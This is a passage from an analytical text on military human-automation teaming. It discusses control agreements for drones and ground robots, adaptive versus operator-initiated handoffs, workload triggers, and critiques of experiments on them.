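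| Return of control | The operator gets A back by saying "my aircraft", at once or as soon as a collision manoeuvre ends. The agent may offer A back, but flies it until the operator confirms its position, heading and remaining battery. |
| Amendment | The operator may withdraw any permission from the agent. Only the platoon leader may add permissions or relax a prohibition. The agent may propose changes, and must repeat any change back before it takes effect. |
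| Conflicts and expiry | Prohibitions override all other clauses. Where no clause applies, the agent may only propose. The agreement ends at 07:00, and any vehicle still out then returns. |

If the operator doesn't respond, the ground robot stays put, but the takeover of A goes ahead. The robot waits for a definite yes because it could get stuck and block the bridge. The takeover has to work even if the operator is wounded or busy returning fire, when nobody may be able to answer.

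The corridor limit can't depend on the operator's attention either. At 15 metres per second, drone A covers 450 metres in the 30 seconds before the agent takes over, which is nearly half the corridor's width. The drone's own flight software therefore has to turn it back at the edge. Each vehicle must also store the lost-communications clause, because without a link it can't get instructions from the agent.

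The operator may tighten the agreement alone but must make a radio call to loosen it. An operator under fire will be tempted to hand the machine more authority than the platoon leader would accept, and the call makes a second person consider the change. The call also causes delay, which may be serious if the radio is busy.

A ten-second veto period will also suit some operators better than others. Barnes and colleagues found that in many of the RoboLeader studies, gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention affected how people worked with agents. Before fixing the veto period, a unit should rehearse the agreement with the operator who will use it.

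### When the agreement doesn't fit

The main weakness of all these methods is that someone has to foresee a situation to write a clause for it. Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002), in *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*, planned an interface for one operator with up to thirty armed drones. They consider it inevitable that the software's model of the world will sometimes omit something important.

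Suppose the drones find that the bridge has collapsed and that fresh tyre tracks lead to a shallow crossing 800 metres upstream, outside the corridor. The play requires pictures of the bridge and its approaches, so the agent photographs the rubble, which breaks no clause. Where no clause applies, the agent may only propose actions, but that rule doesn't help here because the inspection clauses still seem to apply. The operator has to recognise that the play no longer serves the mission, drop it, and ask the platoon leader to widen the corridor.

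Dropping a play is easier if the operator can take over part of the work without flying everything by hand. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes the US Air Force's FLEX-IT interface, which lets an operator move between spoken plays and manual control. In an intermediate mode, the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map into the drone's next stretch of flight path, which typically takes less than a minute. Nineteen drone operators tried storyboards and a demonstration, and their ratings and comments were favourable. These tests support the controls, but an operator still has to notice that a play doesn't fit the situation before using them.

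Permissions can also conflict. Taylor and colleagues extended their scenario on paper to a point where the jet is leaking fuel and the pilot, under stress, stares at a map and doesn't respond to advice. The agent infers that the pilot's capacity has fallen and raises flares and electronic countermeasures from level 3 to 4. Because fuel is short, it lowers evasive manoeuvres from level 3 to 2. Each change is sensible by itself, but together they leave the evasive flying to a pilot whom the agent has just judged less capable. That may still be right, since an unnecessary turn could use up the fuel needed to get home, but the pilot should have considered the combination before take-off.

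The reconnaissance agreement has a similar conflict. A drone that has lost its link must fly back to its launch point, but if its battery is low, the only route short enough may cross the village. Because prohibitions come first, the drone lands in a field and the platoon may lose it. Without an order of precedence, the result would depend on how a programmer happened to arrange the rules.

An operator may also forget a clause. Someone who has just ignored a request about the ground robot, knowing that silence means no, may ignore the takeover notice for A in the same way and lose control of the drone. Ruff and Calhoun report related experiments in which participants assigned new imaging jobs to simulated drones and then rerouted the drones, with the automation for each task set high or low. On average, participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was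 high and the other low. Similar levels also gave better results in a harder follow-up, and the researchers saw signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set.

That is an argument against finely graded contracts. The decision table for the convoy and the levels of PACT both assume that each task should have the authority that suits it, but every extra distinction is one more thing to remember in combat. A designer can compromise by using few levels and stating in each notice what happens if the operator doesn't respond, for example "Agent takes A in 10 seconds unless you refuse".

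Whitlow and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the foresight problem itself. During planning, the operator reviews what information each phase of the mission will require and schedules decision points for it. This mental rehearsal may expose a missing clause. The agent also lists relevant factors for which it had no data. For the bridge, it might warn that its plan ignores damage to the structure. These were design ideas for a DARPA programme, and the paper includes no trial of them.

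### Reusable patterns and adjustable autonomy

Reusing an arrangement that others have examined could save a unit from having to foresee everything itself. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes team patterns for uncrewed naval boats. Each pattern assigns roles and lists what it demands of people and software, along with its expected advantages and drawbacks. The researchers first built two patterns, each with the same level of automation throughout, and showed interfaces for them to two naval experts in a scenario with increasing time pressure. The experts preferred different patterns in different situations, so the researchers built a mixed pattern and showed it to two more experts.

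In the mixed pattern, the agent gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself and proposes ranked actions. It can carry out routine manoeuvres and report afterwards, but safety-critical actions are in a "human-approved" mode. Designers configure these modes before the mission and can lock a critical task so that nobody can switch it to autonomous execution during the mission.

The label is misleading, however. In the detailed design, a "human-approved" action goes ahead once the operator explicitly approves it or a visible veto timer runs out. This is management by exception, even with the lock. If the platoon used this pattern for ground robot C, the robot would drive onto the bridge when the timer ran out, even if its wounded operator hadn't responded. Anyone who adopts a pattern should check what happens in each mode when the operator doesn't respond.

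The four experts' comments support mixing levels, but four opinions of an interface are weak evidence of performance at sea. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the veto design as a concept and say the mixed pattern needs further evaluation. They also list confusion over who is in control as one of its drawbacks, which is consistent with the mode errors in the drone experiments.

Another approach replaces some of the written conditions with a calculation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model an agent's authority, U, as changing continuously:

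rate of change of U = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T is the person's trust in the agent, S is their shared awareness of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the surroundings. Authority increases with T and S and decreases with σ. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the weight of each factor, and people still choose these weights in advance.

Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, in which a person and an agent weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The agent's authority rose slowly during the first half hour. Trust then collapsed too fast for the model to reduce that authority gradually, so it fell abruptly.

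The starting values suggest why the withdrawal came late. Trust starts at 0.40 with a weight of 0.45, shared awareness at 0.25 with a weight of 0.35, and uncertainty at 0.35 with a weight of 0.25. The equation therefore gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, and the effects of awareness and uncertainty cancel. If awareness stayed at that value, this equation would not reduce authority until trust fell below zero. The model also cuts the agent's authority when the person's mental load passes a threshold, whereas the Cognitive Cockpit usually raises it for a struggling pilot. A simulation without human participants can't show which approach is better.

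Janes reports that BAE Systems and QinetiQ, which most of the Cognitive Cockpit team had joined by 2002, have tested controlling drones from a Typhoon fighter under the UK's Project Hera. The drones work from goals, much as in a play. The trials Janes describes took place entirely in a synthetic environment, and real-world tests are due in 2026.

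## Choosing who switches assistance on and off

Such an agreement has to specify who starts a change of control during the mission. Under the bridge agreement, the agent took over drone A either when the operator said "take A", which is adaptable control, or when the operator had sent no command for 20 seconds, which is adaptive control. A third option is for the agent to suggest the change and let the operator decide.

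A suggestion differs from a warning in what happens if the operator doesn't respond. An agent that suggests flying A waits for an answer. If it instead warns that it will fly A and takes over after 10 seconds of silence, the system is switching assistance on and the operator has only a veto.

| | Operator switches | System suggests | System switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator has to do | Notice the need, pick a task, give the order | Judge the suggestion and answer it | Nothing, or veto in time |
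| If the operator is too busy to respond | No help arrives | No help arrives | Help arrives |
| If the system wrongly detects a need | No effect | A needless interruption | A needless change of control |
| Whether the operator knows who has the task | Yes, having ordered the change | Yes, having approved it | Only if the operator notices the signal |

### The case for each arrangement

An operator who hands over a task knows that the agent now has it, and usually remembers why. The handover also doesn't depend on a sensor reading of the operator's state. But it does take attention. Suppose three drones are approaching and a convoy operator wants RoboLeader to decide detours on its own. While watching the drones, the operator has to recognise the overload, remember that the agent can take over routing, and give the order. Some operators will never recognise the overload, because the same overload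 that makes help useful also makes it harder to stop and think about asking for it.

When the system controls the switching, it needs no input from the operator, so it still works when the operator is saturated, wounded or unconscious. Software that pulls a fighter out of a dive just before it would hit the ground has to switch itself on. In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues expect that automation would save lives and aircraft if it engaged rapidly when a pilot was disabled.

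The drawback of letting the system switch assistance on and off is that it can surprise the operator. An operator about to turn a drone left may find that the stick no longer works, or may ignore a drone because they think the agent is still controlling it. If the system takes over because it overestimated the workload, it also interrupts an operator who was coping.

When the system only suggests changes, the operator doesn't have to notice the overload, and control never changes without the operator's agreement. But each suggestion adds a decision when the system estimates that the operator has too much to do. If an operator needs 3 seconds to judge a suggestion and gets one every 20 seconds, suggestions take up 15% of the operator's time. An operator who saves that time by accepting every suggestion effectively lets the system control when assistance switches on and off.

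### The Army aviator experiment

Design guidance has long favoured voluntary handoffs, in which the operator starts or confirms the change, over forced ones, in which the system makes it alone. Some researchers object that confirming a change takes attention, so a forced handoff may be easier on a busy operator. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested both methods on 24 rated (qualified) Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

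The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. When one of four lights came on, they had five seconds to press the matching button. They listened for their own call sign and retuned the radio as instructed, ignoring calls to others. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and a mouse to control the pumps that kept two draining fuel tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80% on three of them and 85% on the joystick task, similar to a novice or slightly better. Handing over everything was therefore not always the best choice.

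The switching relied on a workload model instead of physiological sensing. The researchers gave a workload score to each of the 192 possible combinations of task demands. Because the software could read the scenario file, it could calculate workload over the previous 10 seconds and project it 5 seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the software automated the task that would bring the most relief. When it fell below a lower threshold, the software gave a task back. The researchers also recorded heart activity, pupil size and gaze, but only as outcome measures, and they consider such signals too noisy to drive reliable switching at present. The experiment therefore isolates the handoff, using software that had better information about the next 5 seconds than would be available in a real cockpit.

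Each aviator flew four 10-minute sessions, one for every combination of two handoff methods and two displays. In the voluntary sessions, an on-screen switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced sessions, the software made both changes itself, and the aviator could not start or undo them. The "opaque" display had only the switches. The "transparent" display added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave the aviator some control over how the automation made its choices.

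During each session the simulator froze for questions about the situation, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 for perception, comprehension and projection. The table gives average results, and higher is better in every row except the last.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
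| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs (0.85 and 0.82) than with forced ones (0.70 and 0.57), and radio scores were also much better. Perception was worse with voluntary handoffs (0.51 and 0.60) than with forced ones (0.62 and 0.66). Aviators who judged suggestions may have had less time to look at the lights and gauges, though the experiment can't confirm that explanation. The handoff method had no significant overall effect on workload, so the extra decision was less of a burden than critics of voluntary handoffs feared.

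Part of the gain in comprehension may just be memory. One of the sample comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which gave an advantage to an aviator who had just approved those changes. Knowing who has which task matters a great deal in combat, but it is narrower than understanding the tactical situation, and the scores should not be read as a measure of that broader understanding.

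Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust, although the aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed between the methods. The clearest difference was in gaze. Aviators spent 18% and 33% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated with forced handoffs, compared with 12% and 14% with voluntary ones. The researchers interpret less watching as more trust, which may be right. But the fuel software scored only about 80%, so aviators who stopped checking it because they chose to hand over the task could be showing automation bias.

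"Voluntary" meant accepting or declining a suggestion. The aviators never had to notice their own overload and ask for help unprompted, so the experiment did not test purely adaptable control. "Forced" was stricter than most designers would propose, because the aviator couldn't take a task back, whereas the pilot could interrupt even at the Cognitive Cockpit's "automatic" level. The low comprehension scores might have come from the unrequested takeover, the lack of any override, or both. The experiment did not test a system that switches by itself but gives up control on command, which could do better than the forced sessions.

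### Conflicting results on transparency

In their summary, Vogl and colleagues advise designers to make opaque displays the default. They conclude that transparent displays increased workload and harmed multitasking and system monitoring, while opaque displays improved comprehension and projection. Their averages support the claim about comprehension but appear to contradict those about projection, multitasking and monitoring.

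The aviators anticipated events better with transparent displays, where projection averaged 0.72 and 0.54, than with opaque ones, where it averaged 0.21 and 0.36. They also multitasked more efficiently (0.76 and 0.83 against 0.62 and 0.64), and their warning-light scores were slightly higher. Workload ratings barely changed.

A mistake over signs could explain part of this. In their workload analysis, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, which turned a multitasking efficiency of 0.83 into −0.83. Anyone who forgot the reversal would read the transparent display's better result as a worse one. But they never reversed the projection scores, so that conflict needs another explanation. The main statistical test doesn't resolve it either, because it combined ten measures and showed that the two displays produced different patterns,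 but the direction of each difference has to be read from the averages. The researchers' wording also varies in their conclusion, where they credit transparency with "supporting projection" and then attribute the more stable benefit to opacity.

The spread of the projection scores is also odd. In the opaque, forced sessions their standard deviation was 0.41, about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.21. Five aviators scoring 1 and nineteen scoring 0 would produce these figures. In the other sessions the standard deviation was much smaller, between 0.14 and 0.24. A change in the questions or the scoring between sessions could explain the difference. If so, the projection averages can't fairly compare the displays.

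The comprehension result is more consistent. Opaque displays had the higher average under both handoff methods, though the gap was only 0.03 when handoffs were voluntary. Until the laboratory resolves the other results, this experiment gives designers no good reason to hide the agent's status and reasons from the operator.

The laboratory's fallback advice is to show explanations on demand. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined that idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, with people who used automated advice to manage uninhabited vehicles. Some could choose how much information they saw about the advice, while others had a fixed low or high setting. Greater transparency made people's use of the automation more accurate, but letting them choose the level did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting. Giving operators control of an aid is therefore not in itself an improvement,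 at least when they are choosing how much information to see. Tatasciore and colleagues also warn that more transparency can make people more likely to agree with the advice.

### Direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable control

Sauer and colleagues published a comparison in 2012 that included purely adaptable control. They trained 36 people for three hours on a highly automated simulated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group changed the level of automation themselves. For the second group, the system changed it in response to events, and for the third, in response to the person's performance.

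No arrangement clearly performed best. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance and is better evidence about how the arrangements feel than about how well they work. The experiment also simulated combat stress with noise, which is milder than being under fire.

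Kidwell and colleagues, also in 2012, compared the two arrangements in a setting closer to military work. According to Ruff and Calhoun's summary, each participant supervised several simulated drones. In some trials the system adjusted the automation of an image-analysis task according to how well the participant was doing. In others the participant could change it at any time by making selections in a window.

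Participants were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes when they controlled the automation, but slightly slower at analysing images. Both effects fit the usual argument that managing the automation takes operators time but keeps them alert. The time needed probably also depends on the interface. A spoken order such as "sort the pictures until I'm back" would take less attention than a settings window, and current language-model agents could handle such an order much more flexibly than the software of 2012.

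The experiment also showed a strong link between personality and the level people chose. Highly extraverted participants preferred the highest level, at which the software acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants chose a level that required their consent. This may be harmless in image analysis, but on an armed vehicle, a free choice of level would let the operator's temperament determine whether the software can act without explicit consent. The agreement made before the mission should therefore limit which levels the operator can choose.

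In other experiments with the same simulator, performance-based switching improved performance compared with static automation. Participants in the first of these experiments also preferred it and felt that it reduced their workload. The benefit might have come from the change itself, since any change attracts attention, so the researchers ran a follow-up with 24 people. They changed the level according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for the other. The groups did not differ significantly. That weakens the case for sophisticated monitoring of the operator, though the comparison was imperfect because the performance-based group experienced more changes. Ruff and Calhoun recommend repeating the experiment with the changes matched person by person.

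### Calhoun's argument and the reply

Gloria Calhoun, who worked on these experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has become a leading advocate of adaptable control. She and Ruff argue first that delegating helps operators, because deciding what the software should do requires them to think about the state of the mission. This may be why Kidwell's participants noticed more. The FLEX-IT interface came out of the same approach.

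She and Ruff also warn that automatically raising the level of automation to help an overloaded operator can do more harm than good if the operator loses track of how the system is set. This adds to the mode errors they found between linked tasks, because under system control the levels may also change from one minute to the next.

Calhoun and Ruff concede that managing the levels adds workload, and designers of adaptive systems base their reply on this point. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as meeting users' changing needs, often without explicit instructions. The human factors laboratory at Iowa State University holds that automation must adapt "without constant human direction" to work as a teammate. The reasoning is that help that must be requested will fail the people who need it most. For example, a wounded drone operator can't open a settings window, and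 an operator with two vehicles in trouble probably won't.

The designers also argue that adaptive automation can keep operators alert. O'Hara and Higgins, who reviewed it for the US nuclear regulator, report that researchers consider it a promising remedy for the loss of situation awareness in highly automated systems. An adaptive system can return work to the operator during quiet periods, whereas an operator who decides might leave the software running indefinitely. Both sides want an engaged operator but disagree about whether people stay engaged by choosing their work or by receiving it at the right time.

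Calhoun's evidence comes from people who had enough attention left to manage the automation. The designers' best argument for letting the system switch assistance concerns people who have none left, and neither Sauer's noisy room nor Kidwell's drone simulation tested that condition. Slightly better change detection in a laboratory doesn't show that an operator under fire will remember to delegate, but the possibility that an operator might be unconscious doesn't justify letting the system switch everything.

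A unit can accommodate both arguments by letting the operator control most changes and listing the few that the system may make alone. In the bridge mission, losing drone A because its operator is wounded justifies a takeover by the agent. If an operator is only moderately busy and slow to sort photographs, a suggestion would be enough. The agent could also escalate from a hint to a takeover, as some helicopter assistants do.

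### The 2025 meta-analysis

A recent synthesis covers many more experiments but doesn't settle the dispute. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared changing automation with static automation or manual control. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals.

Automation that changed during use reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75), so the average person using it had a lighter workload than about 69% of people without it. Task performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, and safety measures, such as noticing critical events or recovering from failures, improved by about 0.30. Trust rose by about 0.40, but this estimate was less certain.

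We can't tell from these figures who should do the switching. Johnson counted both system-initiated and user-initiated changes as adaptive, so the same average covers an operator pressing a button and software reacting to a heart monitor. She classified the studies by who had authority over the changes but gives no separate effect for each kind. Her recommendation that systems should switch by themselves and let people override them quickly is plausible, but it rests on her reading of the studies and not on a calculated comparison.

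Even the averages may be unreliable. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the selection or repeat the calculation. Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies disagreed but gives none. The three confidence intervals she gives in full are all exactly 0.5 wide, which is unlikely when different sets of studies would have measured each outcome, unless she rounded heavily. She also names the wrong co-authors for Sauer's study and attributes its finding of no clear performance benefit to a "low-stress setting", although the experiment included noise.

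The individual studies she describes are more useful. In experiments on supervising robots, de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found that workload was lower with aid that appeared only in busy periods than with permanent aid or none, and that people trusted it more by the end of the session. This supports adaptive over static automation for work much like the convoy operator's. Johnson also gives a reason for the anxiety in Sauer's performance-triggered group. Operators may worry about "being taken over" whenever they falter, which distracts them when they are already struggling.

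The meta-analysis provides modest support for automation that can change during a mission, but it does not prove that the system should make the changes.

### Returning the task to the operator

Whoever switches assistance on need not be the one who switches it off. An operator who gets a task back needs to know what happened while the agent had it. For example, a drone may have changed course, used half its battery and found something worth another look. The bridge agreement therefore requires the operator to confirm the drone's state before taking the task back.

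Automatic return can skip this step. In the forced sessions of the aviator experiment, the software took tasks and gave them back without asking. Vogl and colleagues interpret the low comprehension scores as a sign that aviators had to rebuild their understanding after each change. This fits the earlier research they cite, in which sudden transfers of control reduced awareness. The experiment didn't measure takeovers and returns separately, so it can't show how much of the harm came from abrupt returns. In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues also recommend ample warning before a return.

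An experiment on drone cameras suggests what a useful warning could look like. Ruff and Calhoun describe three ways of moving an operator's attention from one drone's camera to another's. The first switched directly from the old picture to the new one. In the second, the view rose above the first drone, paused for two seconds high over the second, and descended into its picture over five seconds. In the third, the operator could look around from the high point and press a button to begin the descent. The gradual transitions took several seconds longer but improved people's decisions about where to point the new camera. The results also favoured letting the operator control the view from above.

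That experiment is indirect evidence, because no agent in it was handing back a task. But the operator's problem is much the same, and the remedy would be easy to copy. Before handing back control of drone A, the agent could show a map with the path the drone has flown and its next turn, and let the operator press a button when ready.

A system that decides for itself when to return a task can also get stuck repeatedly taking it over and giving it back. Suppose the system measures the operator's workload at 90 on a scale of 100 and takes over routing, which accounts for 30 points. Workload falls to 60. If the rule is to return routing below 65, the system gives it back immediately and workload rises to 90 again. The reading was low only because the system was helping. Before returning a task, the system should therefore estimate what the workload would be afterward, as the aviator experiment's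 model could, or ask the operator.

A system can also fail in the opposite way, by taking over tasks and not handing them back. In the first drone experiment with performance-based switching, increases in automation outnumbered decreases. People performed well at high levels because the software was doing much of the work, yet they rarely met the criteria for a reduction. They therefore tended to stay at the levels where complacency is most likely. The researchers then made the criteria for a reduction easier to meet than those for an increase. This kept people at lower levels of automation, and they still analysed images faster and more accurately than with static automation.

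An operator who decides when to take a task back from the agent may also never do so. That can be sensible if the agent does the task well, but the operator's skill may fade. Only two of the studies in Johnson's synthesis tested manual performance after a period of adaptive help. One found no difference from static help, and the other found a slight decline. For skills a unit expects to need when the software fails, training is safer than hoping operators will practise during missions.

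Under the bridge agreement's rule for drone A, the agent can only offer to return control, and it keeps the task if the operator doesn't respond. This rule suits most tasks, because a drone that nobody is flying is more dangerous than one the agent flies for another minute. For a takeover, a cautious designer might choose the reverse, so that silence leaves the task with the operator.

Decision authority can change faster than physical control. The agent's permission to fire the convoy's gun can lapse at once, because the gun can stop firing whether or not the operator is ready to take over. But somebody always has to steer a moving vehicle, so the agent can't give up control until someone else is ready to take it.

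Returning control to the operator is hardest when the agent can't postpone it. If drone B's navigation fails while the operator is talking on the radio, the agent can no longer fly the planned route, and the operator isn't ready to take over. The agreement then needs a safe action that doesn't require either of them to be at full capacity, such as stopping a ground vehicle or holding a drone in a level turn. This gives the operator some time to look at the map before touching the controls. How much time depends on the vehicle, its battery and any enemy fire.

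## Choosing the signal and setting the threshold

If a system switches assistance on by itself, or suggests doing so, its designers must choose a trigger, which is the event, measurement or command that starts the change. They must also decide how strong the signal has to be before the system acts. If either choice is poor, an overloaded operator may get no help, or the system may take a task from someone who was coping.

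### Five kinds of trigger

The usual classification has five families. Raja Parasuraman and others proposed it in 1992 for cockpit automation, and it still covers most systems.

| Trigger | What the system measures | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Something in the mission, such as an enemy radar signal | Almost none | Ignores events nobody listed; helps operators who don't need it |
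| Operator performance | Speed or accuracy on the operator's tasks | Often a minute or more | Reacts only after mistakes; counts bad luck as overload |
| Physiological measurement | Heart, brain, pupils or gaze | Seconds to minutes | Counts fear, movement or sensor noise as overload |
| Model of the operator | The demands of the current tasks, from which software predicts workload | None; the prediction can run ahead | Treats every operator as average |
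| Combination | Two or more of the above | That of the slowest signal it waits for | Depends on the mix; harder to test and explain |

Critical events are the simplest trigger. An aircraft can switch on its defences when it detects anti-aircraft radar, and the convoy's agent could take over routing whenever two or more drones appear. Such a rule needs no sensor on the operator, and planners can fit it to the unit's tactics because they write it with the rest of the mission. But someone has to foresee the event, and the rule doesn't account for how the operator is doing. The convoy's agent would take over routing from an expert who was coping with two drones, but wouldn't help a tired novice facing one.

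A performance trigger adjusts to the individual operator, for example by counting missed messages or timing responses to a warning light. It can react only once the operator has begun to fail, and it needs several responses to distinguish a decline from a single slip. A slow response also does not always indicate overload, because the operator may be unskilled or busy with something more important.

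Physiological triggers can detect strain while the operator is still performing well. They also work when the operator is only watching a screen and does nothing that software could score. But a racing pulse may come from fear or a steep climb rather than mental workload.

A model predicts workload from the operator's current tasks, as the switching software in the Army aviator experiment did. The system can then help before workload peaks, but the prediction is the same for everyone with those tasks. Combining signals is meant to offset such weaknesses. For example, the system could check for slow responses only after drones have appeared.

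In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) sort triggers by where the information comes from, and include triggers based on time and place, such as ten miles before an aircraft starts its descent. They point out that researchers have paid much more attention to when help should start than to when it should stop, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

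### The 2009 test of a performance trigger

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports the best-known early military test of a performance trigger. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 ran five-minute reconnaissance missions on a simulator, doing four jobs at once. They had six seconds to identify each of twenty targets detected by a drone. They restarted or rerouted a ground robot, which stopped seven times. They acknowledged radio messages that used their own call sign. An icon on the map moved eight times per mission, and they pressed the space bar whenever they noticed.

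The trigger came from the map task, where people often miss changes. In a preliminary experiment, participants noticed 35% of the moves on the map while they were working on drone targets, and only 13% while a status bar was flashing elsewhere on the screen. When the number of targets doubled, detection during the drone task fell from 42% to 28%. This suggested that performance on the map task could indicate how much attention an operator had left.

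Halfway through a mission, after four icons had moved, the software could switch on automatic target recognition, which identified the remaining targets. This aid never came on in manual missions, always came on in static missions, and came on in adaptive missions only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the four moves. Once on, it stayed on until the mission ended. Each participant ran four missions of each kind. The table shows averages for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

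| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both clearly helped people notice changes and reduced their workload. Adaptive automation did better than static on every measure, though the difference on the situation questions was not statistically significant. The paper's results section reports a 54% gain in noticing changes, but a rise from 42.9% to 57.8% is a gain of about 35%.

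Withholding the aid from people who were doing well can't account for much of the adaptive missions' 15-point advantage over the static missions. The aid stayed off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same aid at the same moment as in the static missions. Even if performance in the four missions without aid had risen from the static average to a perfect score, the adaptive average would have risen by less than 4 points. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they excluded the participants who hadn't received the aid. The advantage might be due to chance or to some other difference between the missions. The experiment is good evidence that taking over target recognition frees an operator's attention, but much weaker evidence that using performance to trigger the aid improves results.

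Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that adaptive aid makes operators' performance more equal, because thirteen participants who received it caught up with three who had done too well to get it. But the test that determined who got aid was very short, with only four moves. If each move is independent, an operator who notices 60% of moves still has an 18% chance of catching at most one of four and so getting unneeded help. An operator who notices only 30% has a 35% chance of catching at least two and getting no help. After such a short test sorts people into good and bad performers, their scores will tend to be closer on the next one, whatever help they get. Eight moves would give a better estimate but would have taken the whole five minutes.

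### What later experiments changed

Crystal Miller's 2013 US Air Force thesis, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, summarises the work that followed. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) had an experimenter judge how well participants detected changes and adjust the automation accordingly. The results supported adding help when the load was high and removing it when the load was low, but showed that the trigger needed to respond faster. Calhoun's drone experiments then based the switching on several tasks at once, and participants performed better than with static automation.

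Miller set out to fix a flaw in those drone experiments. The software counted every task equally, so participants could keep the automation low by rushing through easy, unimportant tasks. One reported doing a simple health check on the drones quickly because it was easier than analysing images. An operator who did this would appear to perform well while neglecting the most important work.

Miller tested 32 people, most of them military employees, in three 15-minute trials each. The software timed their responses on five tasks. A response slower than an expected range added to a running tally, and a faster one subtracted from it. When the tally reached an upper or lower limit, the level of automation for image analysis rose or fell. Every task counted for one point for half of the participants, while important tasks counted for more for the rest. Spotting a red aircraft counted for five points,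 and the limits were only four points from the starting position, so the response to a single aircraft could change the level.

The weights did not significantly change accuracy on the images, which averaged 69% with them and 68% without. But participants with the weighted tally reported less surprise at the automation's behavior, even though the automation level changed seven to nine times per trial instead of about four. People may accept a change more easily when it follows an obvious lapse, such as missing a red aircraft.

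Some of those extra changes may have come from a badly set threshold. Miller took the expected times from earlier pilot studies, which gave 6 to 9 seconds for a red aircraft. Her participants took 3.8 seconds on average, so a typical response counted as fast. With the weighted tally, catching an aircraft would often lower the level and missing one would often raise it, whether or not the participant's workload had changed. A unit that wants a performance trigger should set the expected times with its own operators and recheck them after the operators have had more practice.

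### Signals from the body

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, describe a control station for several drones that adapts to a combination of a physiological signal (the operator's gaze), the condition of the drones and the state of the mission. In an experiment with 30 volunteers on simulated reconnaissance and strike missions, the average mission completion rate was 97.3% with the adaptive station and 95.4% with a conventional one, and the success rates were 90.4% and 88.4%. Pupil size and gaze also indicated a lower workload with the adaptive station. These differences were statistically significant, but the gains in performance were only about two percentage points. The adaptive station also had four functions that the conventional one lacked, so the experiment can't separate the value of tracking gaze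 from that of the extra functions.

A stricter design gives two groups the same help and varies only whether it follows the person's own signals. Researchers did this with 36 people and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In one group, each participant's EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Each member of the second group received the sequence of switches produced by someone in the first. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, so the timing of the switches mattered, not just the switching itself. This supports a physiological trigger more directly than the drone station does, although following a moving target on a screen is much simpler than supervising a convoy.

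Physiological signals are hard to measure outside the laboratory. According to Feigh and colleagues, early EEG equipment was too cumbersome for field use, its signals were hard to read in noisy surroundings, and researchers had to keep retuning the software for each person. In 2012 they expected smaller, more sensitive sensors to make such systems practical. Progress since then has been slow, at least in cockpits. In November 2025, the Army researchers behind the aviator experiment still considered heart, pupil and gaze signals too noisy for reliable switching.

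Afergan (2014) used two methods to limit the harm from bad readings in a simulator for planning drone routes. The system adapted only when it had high confidence in its model of the user, and it changed only parts of the display that the user had no reason to be watching. But a system that waits for high confidence will miss some people who need help.

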